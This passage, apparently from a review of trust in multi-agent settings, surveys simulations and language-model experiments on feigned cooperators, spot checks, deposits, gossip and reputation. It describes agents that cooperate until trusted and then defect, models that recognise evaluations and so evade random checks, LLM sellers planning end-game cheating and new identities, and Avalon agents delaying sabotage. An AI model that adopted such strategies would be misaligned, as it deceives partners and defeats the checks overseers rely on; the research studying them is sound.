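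| Agent | Partner | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant | Tolerant | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| Tolerant | Exploiter expecting a tolerant agent | −1.41 | −0.98 |
| Suspicious | Suspicious | −1.28 | −1.20 |
| Suspicious | Exploiter expecting a tolerant agent | −0.91 | −1.81 |

The exploiter lowered the tolerant agent's score by 0.30 points a round. Its gain of 0.13 may be due to chance, since the standard errors were as high as 0.1. Trying to exploit a suspicious agent greatly lowered the exploiter's score, but two suspicious agents did somewhat worse than two tolerant ones. In the equilibrium of this small game, the first player mostly chooses the tolerant setting, but chooses the suspicious one 12% of the time. Occasional suspicion is useful because an exploiter cannot know which cutoff it faces.

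All the pairings eventually reached mutual cooperation, so the exploiter had an advantage only early on. Its goals never changed, and it behaved well because it expected the test to catch defection. A partner that learned exactly as a cooperative learner would, and then started defecting, would pass every test before it defected.

Adversaries can also attack the methods agents use to judge others. Fujimoto and Pedersen (2021) argue in *Adversarial Attacks in Cooperative AI* that three prominent methods for learning to cooperate have weaknesses an adversary could exploit. They tested one of the three and confirmed that interference can keep a group from learning to cooperate fully.

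### Checking at random

Checking every move takes a lot of effort if an agent's actions are hard to observe. In *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, Han, Perret and Powers (2020) simulate players who reduce this effort by trusting. Each player starts with Tit-for-Tat and checks every move. Once its partner has cooperated three more times than it has defected, the player cooperates and checks only a quarter of the rounds at random. If it catches a defection, it goes back to Tit-for-Tat. A feigned cooperator can exploit this player by cooperating until it has earned trust and defecting from then on.

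In this model, an agent earns 1 point per round for mutual cooperation, 2 for exploiting a cooperator, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for being exploited. In a 50-round game, the feigned cooperator defects an average of four times before a check exposes it, earning about 8 points from those defections. It would have earned 47 points by continuing to cooperate for the remaining 47 rounds.

Each check deducts 0.25 points from the truster's score. Spot checks leave the truster about 9 points better off than checking every round if the partner is a real cooperator, and about 3 points worse off if the partner is a feigned one, so they are the better choice unless more than about three quarters of partners are feigned. In the simulations, trusting players were the most common type when the deduction for checking was low or moderate. When the deduction was low but trusting players rarely checked,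 feigned cooperators did well, and overall cooperation was lower than in populations without trust-based strategies.

Feigned cooperators took over almost completely when games lasted about 20 rounds and payoffs were 1,000 times larger. In longer games, trusting players could remain the most common type even at high stakes, because the gains from cooperating with each other made up for the early losses. Han and colleagues assume that feigned cooperators know exactly when their partners begin to trust them, and call this the worst case for cooperation. An agent can do better than this worst case by not revealing when it stops checking.

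Spot checks are much less useful if the partner can recognize them. Recent language models increasingly recognize tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026), quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor GPT-6 Astra showed. In the example above, a feigned cooperator that recognizes half of the checks and cooperates during them gets away with an average of seven defections instead of four. If it recognizes nine checks in ten, the average rises to about 22.

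### Giving recent behavior more weight

A trust score that weights all past moves equally reacts slowly to betrayal. If cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0, a partner that has cooperated 100 times could defect 100 times before its score fell to one half. A score that moves a tenth of the way toward the value of each new move would fall below one half after seven defections.

*Achieving Trust-Based and Privacy-Preserving Customer Selection in Ubiquitous Computing* (2019) simulates a participant that behaves well for five tasks and then submits false feedback. The participant's trust score reached 0.82 when old behavior kept its full weight. When a factor discounted older behavior, the cheating triggered a "circuit breaker" at the sixth task, and trust recovered only slowly.

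Discounting the past also makes a traitor easier to forgive. In simulations of connected devices, *A Prospect Theoretic Approach for Trust Management in IoT Networks* (2018) found that a score that weights good and bad behavior equally recovers from an attack as quickly as it falls. The paper proposes a score that falls quickly and recovers slowly, and an attacker's score was still low after it had behaved well for the last 200 time slots. The 2014 study of video streaming also recommends that trust fall faster than it rises, and in the simulated environments of *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) it falls three times as fast.

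Such a ratio limits how often an on-off cheat can defect. If each cooperative move adds 1 point of trust and each defection removes m points, a cheat can keep its score steady by defecting in 1/(1 + m) of its rounds. That is half its rounds at a ratio of one to one and a quarter at three to one. Limiting the cheat to 5% would take a ratio of 19 to one. But an honest partner that defects by mistake in 5% of rounds would then barely keep its score steady, and a run of bad luck could ruin it. Any ratio that holds cheating below the honest error rate will also lower honest partners' scores over time.

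Agents that give too much weight to recent events can also fail to develop trust. *Decoding trust* (2023) studies Q-learners in a game where one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to return a share. When the learning rate was high, new experience quickly overwrote what the players had learned, and they learned neither to invest nor to return a share.

### Raising the stakes slowly, or capping them

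Giving more weight to recent behavior helps only after the first betrayal. To limit the harm it can do, people often start with small risks and gradually take larger ones, according to *A mechanistic model of trust based on neural information processing* (2024).

Suppose two agents play six rounds, and the stakes double each time from 1 to 32. With the usual payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, a trusting agent gains 2 points per unit of stakes over mutual defection if its partner cooperates, and loses 1 if the partner betrays it. After a betrayal it defects. The table compares its total gain with what it would have gained if the stakes had been 32 from the start:

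| When the partner betrays | Stakes double from 1 to 32 | Stakes of 32 in every round |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | −1 | −32 |
| Round 2 | 0 | 32 |
| Round 3 | 2 | 96 |
| Round 6 | 30 | 288 |
| Never | 126 | 384 |

With doubling stakes, the trusting agent can never end up more than 1 point behind. But a selfish partner that knows there are six rounds will wait for the last one, where it gains 32 points by defecting and loses nothing afterwards. Until then it behaves exactly like a real cooperator, so the agent learns nothing about its intentions. If there were eight real cooperators for every feigned one at the start, the odds that the partner is real are still 8 to 1 going into the last round, which is the most dangerous.

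This protection also lowers the scores of two real cooperators from 384 points each to 126. Starting small leaves the agent better off only if the partner betrays in the first round. It would raise the agent's average score only if about nine in ten partners betrayed that early. An agent that could not survive a loss of 32 points might still prefer to start small.

An agent can also cap what a partner can take in any one round. If the cap is below the point at which betrayal becomes profitable (18 times the usual stakes in the earlier example, with a discount factor of 0.9), even a feigned cooperator has no reason to defect. The agent then does not need to know its partner's intentions, only roughly how much the partner values the future. With a cap of 18, two real cooperators each lose 28 points in a round that could have had stakes of 32. They can avoid this loss by splitting the deal into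 smaller parts, but some things, such as a secret, cannot be handed over in harmless portions.

A good record on small tasks should not qualify an agent for large ones. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) notes that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk work. It separates reputation, an agent's public history, from trust, a threshold each client sets for a particular task. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a similar principle in ERC-8004, a standard for identifying and rating software agents on a blockchain. Client ratings can be enough for low-stakes tasks, but high-stakes tasks call for financial guarantees or technical proof that the agent did the work correctly.

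### Deposits and binding agreements

A deposit that an agent loses if it cheats makes betrayal less profitable without limiting the size of the deal. In a single round at 32 times the usual stakes, a traitor gains 32 points but loses 18 in later rounds, so a deposit of more than 14 points makes betrayal unprofitable if the agent always forfeits it. If the victim can prove only half of all betrayals, the deposit has to exceed 28 points.

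Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, analyze how large deposits must be in markets where software agents can abandon their names. A good reputation brings an agent more business, which gives it more to lose but also more to steal at once. Let θ be the share of the entrusted money that a cheat can take, f the fee an honest agent earns on it, and a the cost of tying up one unit of deposit. If an agent looks only at the current period, and ignoring what it would save by doing poor work, the deposit must be at least this share of the money:

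(θ − f − r) / (1 − a)

Here r is the cost of starting again after cheating, as a share of the money an agent with the best possible reputation handles. If a cheat can take 80% of the money it handles, the fee is 5%, tying up a deposit costs 2% of the deposit and a new name is free, the agent must deposit about 77% of the money it handles. This costs an honest agent about 1.5% of that money, or almost a third of its fee. The required deposit is smaller for an agent that values its future business, and closer to the full amount for an agent that can quickly rebuild a reputation under a new name.

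Deposits can also help reveal an agent's intentions. A feigned cooperator loses no more than an honest agent by making a cooperative move, but it expects to lose a deposit that an honest agent expects to get back. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, using a simulated market where OpenAI's GPT-4o, an older language model, played all the buyers and sellers. A seller made $4 on an honest high-quality sale and $6 by selling a low-quality product as high-quality. Sellers could attach an $8 deposit to a high-quality claim, which a buyer could challenge for $1. A cheating seller that lost its deposit lost $2 overall, so cheating with a deposit earned less on average than honesty if buyers challenged more than a quarter of such sales.

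With only ratings to restrain them, sellers made an average of 45.8 deceptive sales per run, or about 13% of the total. When deposits were available, the number fell to 14.0, or 3%, and both buyers and honest trade benefited. Deposits were voluntary, so sellers could still cheat without one. The researchers asked sellers about their plans in the market without deposits. All intended to exploit the end of the game, and 63% considered returning under a new identity. Only 16% showed signs of the reputation lag plan and only 23% of the value imbalance plan, both of which Kerr and Cohen had tested.

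Deposits worked less well when Lei and colleagues told sellers they were in a price war. Deceptive sales averaged 8.0 with deposits and 9.8 without, a difference well within the variation between runs. The platform still set all the prices, so the price-war messages changed the sellers' behavior without changing their payoffs. Lei and colleagues ran each condition only five times and treat the results as showing the direction of the effects, not their exact size.

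A deposit is only as good as the procedure for deciding who forfeits it. Buyers in this market could check a product's quality with certainty after the purchase, but advice or research is much harder to judge. Judging also costs money, and *Anduin* (2026) points out that the fees for evaluators who release escrowed payments can be far larger than the payments themselves, which are often less than a cent.

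Binding agreements work in the same way, except that the penalty comes after the betrayal. Honest agents don't have to tie up money, but the victim must be able to find the defector and collect the penalty. An agent that can vanish under a new name has to pay in advance, which turns the agreement into a deposit. Language models can write such contracts for themselves, but someone still has to enforce them.

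*Words are not Wind* (2023) models a weaker kind of agreement in the prisoner's dilemma, in which players publicly commit to cooperate and lose only reputation if they break their word. Its players trust strangers at first, because if everyone began with complete distrust, nobody would enter an agreement, and players who cooperate only within agreements would never cooperate. But reputation deters feigned cooperators only while they still need other partners.

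## Language-model agents that judge and choose partners

The learners in the earlier experiments start without a strategy and need thousands of games to find a good one. Agents that run on large language models are trained before they play. Their training text probably includes many descriptions of the prisoner's dilemma and Tit-for-Tat, so they can reason about retaliation and reputation in their first game. The model usually stays the same during play. A program puts the rules, the agent's goal and a record of past rounds into the prompt, and the agent adapts by reading that record. Agents can also question a partner, make promises and tell others how the partner behaved.

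A defector that can plan can work out, without much trial and error, that partners who trust it are profitable to exploit. But its victim can warn all the other agents with a single message. Researchers have so far tested the warnings more thoroughly than the planning. None of the models they used is among the strongest available in December 2026, and some are more than two years old.

### Defection in single games

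*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language-model agents in four games, including a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1. Four of the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. The other two ran on Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. Each agent was told to maximize its own points.

In single games, every model except GPT-4o defected almost always. GPT-4o (May 2024) cooperated about half the time in most of the games, and the others exploited it. It averaged 0.72 points in the prisoner's dilemma, less than the 1 point it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting.

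Tewolde and colleagues then added rules that can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. None of these rules let the agents choose their partners. In the reputation versions, the program gave each agent a new random partner every round and showed it that partner's last three rounds. A fuller version also showed how the partner's own partners had behaved. In the repeated game, the same agents kept playing each other.

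A mediator is a program that plays for any agent that delegates its move. For example, it can cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does, so nobody can exploit an agent that delegates. A contract requires players to transfer points to each other depending on their moves. If a player who defects against a cooperator must give the cooperator 2 points, the defector earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating becomes the better move whatever the partner does. The agents proposed mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

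The table gives average payoffs over the four games, on a scale where 0% means that everyone defects and 100% that everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which the models that earn more gradually replace the others:

| Added rule | All models equally common | After better-earning models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | Not calculated |
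| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | Not calculated |
| Repeated play | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Reputation helped least. The human subjects in Duffy and Ochs had also made little use of a partner's history when they could not refuse the partner. The models defected 80 to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the last round, but they cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record yet.

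The fuller record brought no improvement, and the small drop in payoffs is within the margin of error. It should have helped agents tell a punisher from an exploiter, as the reputation norms for Q-learners do. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may handle the extra information badly.

Contracts worked best, but they may have given agents another way to exploit a generous partner. In the public goods game, a group version of the dilemma, each player earns 1 point if everyone defects and 1.5 if everyone cooperates. Under contracts, the agent running on Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than if everyone had defected, while the one running on Qwen averaged 1.78. The standard errors were large (0.62 and 0.29), so chance may explain much of the gap, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts.

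### Gossip about strangers

Reputation was far more effective when agents could describe each other in words. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had nine agents play a donation game in random pairs, with no choice of partner. One agent, the donor, could give up 1 point so that the other received 5. The recipient then posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Every agent could read all the messages before its next move. No pair met twice, so a recipient could not reward or punish its donor directly.

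The prompts told all the agents to care only about their own long-term points. The researchers ran the game for 36 rounds, but in the main version they told the agents that it would continue indefinitely. The table shows how often donors gave, including the results with a known last round from the appendix of *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*:

| Model | No gossip, no known end | Gossip, no known end | Gossip, known last round |
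|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |

Most models gave only when a good reputation could benefit them later. The reasoning version of DeepSeek also stopped giving when the researchers lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.1, which is too low for a reputation to be worth building in this game. With gossip, GPT-4o Mini gave almost every time, even when the last round was known or the discount factor was low. A defector who could choose partners would pick GPT-4o Mini for the same generosity that makes it look like the most trustworthy model in the table.

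Several differences could explain why reputation worked so much better here than in the experiment by Tewolde and colleagues. The recipient gains five times what the donor gives up, compared with twice in their prisoner's dilemma. Future payoffs also count for more, and all nine agents run on the same model, so they tend to interpret a situation the same way.

When Zhu and colleagues replaced the agents' messages with a bare 1 or 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents had been told which number was good. Even then, several models cooperated less than they did with full messages. The Q-learners of 2021 also had trouble agreeing on what their labels meant. Language-model agents can avoid this problem by using words such as "generous" and "selfish", whose meanings they already share.

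### Attackers that gossip could catch

Zhu and colleagues also added an agent that always defected and never posted a message. The others cooperated with it less after 30 encounters than after eight, as complaints about it accumulated. In another test, two attackers always defected, praised each other and falsely criticized everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the attackers. Zhu and colleagues think this happened because the agents compared the public messages with their own experience.

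The attackers defected from their first move instead of cooperating first and betraying later, so they began to earn a bad reputation immediately and were easy to identify. The researchers did let donors post false reports about their own moves, and some weaker models defected while claiming to have cooperated. An agent that cooperates at first so that it can betray later doesn't have to lie like this, because the early praise for it is true.

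The donation game also gives an agent that feigns cooperation little reason to delay its betrayal. Every gift takes one point from the donor, so no round offers an unusually large gain from defecting. With nine agents and 36 rounds, each agent is the donor only four times. A test of feigned cooperation would need longer games and an occasional round with much higher stakes. Gossip could then limit how often an attacker succeeds, but the first victim would have heard only praise of the attacker.

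The study also included a market game in which buyers could refuse to trade with the seller they met. This gave them limited partner choice, since they could not pick a different seller for that round. Gossip again raised the agents' payoffs.

### Long memories and lasting grudges

Longer records make it easier to catch a partner who cheats only slightly more often than honest partners make mistakes. But for language models, a longer record can also destroy cooperation. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds with fixed partners. They varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80. They tested seven models with downloadable weights: Gemma 3 12B, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B.

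Seven models each played four games. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the model saw more past rounds. GPT-OSS 20B cooperated 92% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when it saw two past rounds, and 21% when it saw 80. In a trust game, Gemma's cooperation rate fell from 51% to under 10%. But the effect was much weaker in the prisoner's dilemma than in the other games, with five of the seven models almost always cooperating at every history length from one round to 80.

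Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to defections staying in the prompt. One defection provokes retaliation, and the agents keep reading about both for dozens of rounds. To separate the effect of the record's content from that of its length, they kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested this way, so length alone was not the cause. Asking the models to reason before each move often made the decline worse, possibly because the reasoning focused on past defections.

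This treatment would be dangerous with a partner who really had cheated, because it deletes the evidence. Showing the agent fewer rounds has a similar drawback, because an agent that soon forgets betrayals does less to deter them.

An agent could instead keep the full record outside the prompt and give the model a short summary, such as how often the partner has defected compared with the normal rate of mistakes. Liu and colleagues propose research on summaries and selective forgetting but did not test either. They retrained Mistral on examples of forward-looking reasoning, after which it cooperated 100% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma with 80 visible rounds, up from 85%. But 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, and the retrained model played against copies of itself. It may have become an unconditional cooperator, which would make it easy for a defector to exploit.

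### Agents that make and cut ties

In the studies covered so far, the program determined which agents met. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, let language-model agents choose their partners. In their system, RepuNet, the agents' network starts with no ties. After each encounter, an agent writes a short description of its partner, gives it a score between −1 and 1, and decides whether to keep a tie to it for future games. The agent can also gossip about the partner to a third agent, which judges how credible the gossip is and may cut its own tie to the partner as a result.

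Twenty agents running on GPT-4o mini played three games, five times each. One was a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. In another, agents decided whether to join an energy-saving program that would benefit everyone but inconvenience them. In the third, an agent received an investment after promising how to divide the proceeds, and could then break the promise. The table shows how often agents cooperated in the last five rounds:

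| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Ren and colleagues gave half of the agents in the prisoner's dilemma a selfish personality and the other half an altruistic one. If all the agents played equally often, the selfish half cooperated at least 86% of the time under the full system, and the altruistic half cooperated at most 18% of the time without it. The system therefore changed behavior far more than the assigned personalities did. Qwen3 Plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were newer models at the time, gave similar results in the same game. Both cooperated 95% of the time under the full system, compared with 10% and 25% respectively without it.

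In the networks that Ren and colleagues show, agents with good reputations formed dense clusters and left the defectors isolated. It is unclear how much of the cooperation came from this sorting, because no version of the experiment kept the reputations but assigned partners at random. Agents may have cooperated mainly because they treated partners according to the partners' reputation scores, or because the prompts made them think about their own reputation.

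Gossip contributed little, and about 90% of it in the energy-saving game was positive. Praise helps an agent find good partners but does not warn it about bad ones. By contrast, when the reasoning models in the study by Zhu and colleagues saw a defection, about three quarters of their messages were harsh criticism.

The RepuNet experiments also included no agent instructed to earn a high score and then exploit it. The selfish agents could have discovered this strategy, but they had no special reason to, since every round of the prisoner's dilemma had the same stakes. An agent that builds up ties by cooperating could then betray many trusting partners at once.

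### Choosing teammates who may be traitors

*Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 agents in the board game *The Resistance: Avalon*, where feigning cooperation is part of the game. In the five-player version, three players are good and two are secretly evil, and the evil players know each other. Each round, a leader proposes a team for a mission and everyone votes on it. Any evil player on the team can secretly make the mission fail. The good side needs three successful missions out of five, but the evil side still wins if it can then identify Merlin, a good player who knows who is evil.

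An evil player who lets the first mission succeed looks loyal and has a better chance of joining a later team, whereas sabotage reveals that the team contained a traitor. The prompts told evil players to appear trustworthy but let them decide when to sabotage. Ellawela compared 18 games in which the models had different amounts of time to reason. Evil players let early missions succeed in none of the six games with little reasoning, five of the six with a medium amount and four of the six with the most. In 76 other games with little reasoning, they did so 36% of the time, so zero out of six was partly luck. Even compared with that 36%, nine of the twelve games with more reasoning suggests that extra reasoning made the agents more likely to delay sabotage to gain trust.

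Ellawela studied reputation by having the same five agents play 50 games in a row. The agents received new random roles for each game and learned everyone's role when it ended. Each agent kept notes on the others. By game 20, two agents had collected the most positive descriptions, such as "trustworthy" and "straightforward". Over the next 30 games, these two got 46% more places on teams than the two agents with the fewest such descriptions. The difference was still 38% when Ellawela left out the places that leaders gave themselves.

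This preference had little basis. All five agents ran on the same model, and the program drew their roles at random, so a player with a fine record was as likely as anyone else to be evil in the next game. An agent named Bob warned in game 35 that "anchoring off past games can be a trap". The descriptions also depended on past roles. The other agents called Bob straightforward 27 times after games he played as good, and never after games he played as evil. An agent could therefore earn a better reputation just by drawing good roles more often.

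A good reputation should therefore have helped an agent when it was evil, because it made leaders more likely to put the agent on a team. Ellawela did not count team places separately for good and evil players, so the size of this benefit is unknown. The overall results do not suggest that memory favored deceivers. In groups of five to ten, the evil side won 40 of 60 games with memory and 48 of 60 matching games without it, a difference that chance could explain. Remembering how each player behaves when evil may have helped the good side as much as misplaced trust hurt it.

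### People choosing between humans and AI

People also have to decide whether to trust language-model agents. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) studied this choice in three experiments with 975 participants, reported in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*. Their conference paper, *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, describes two experiments with 675 participants in more detail.

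In each round, a person called the selector has 10 points and meets two candidates. The selector can ask each candidate a question and read the answers before investing the points in one candidate or keeping them. An investment triples to 30 points, and the chosen candidate decides how many to return. The selector always meets a new combination of candidates and sees no records of individual candidates. In the mixed groups, five of the ten candidates were people and five were bots running on GPT-4o. The bots had no instructions about strategy.

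The bots returned 19.1 points on average and the human candidates 11.4, so a selector gained about 9 points by investing in a bot and 1.4 by investing in a person. Selectors who were not told that some candidates were bots chose people 53% of the time, which is no different from chance. They could have noticed that the bots' answers were more than twice as long.

The selectors had noticed that some candidates were generous but did not know which. They expected the bots to return 13.7 points, far less than the bots actually returned. By the last round, they also expected 13.7 points from people, who returned only 9.7. The human candidates benefited because the bots' generosity had raised the selectors' expectations of them.

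In the second experiment, an icon showed some of the selectors which candidates were bots. These selectors avoided the bots at first, but the icon let them learn how each kind of candidate behaved, and over ten rounds they came to choose bots more often than people. The icon did not entirely correct the beliefs of the selectors, who continued to underestimate the bots.

A label of this kind lets people judge a group but not its individual members. That was enough here because all the bots ran on the same model and none tried to cheat. In the labelled condition, honest bots returned 19.2 points and people returned 12.2. If some bots had instead kept all 30 points, bots would have remained the better choice on average until more than 36% of them were cheats. Until then, each cheat could benefit from the honest bots' reputation.

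The preference for bots could also outlast the behavior that justified it. In the single games of Tewolde and colleagues, GPT-4o was the only model that often cooperated, while newer models told to maximize their own points almost always defected. Someone who learned to trust bots by playing with GPT-4o would need new experience, or records of each bot's behavior, to discover that a newer bot had been told to keep the money.
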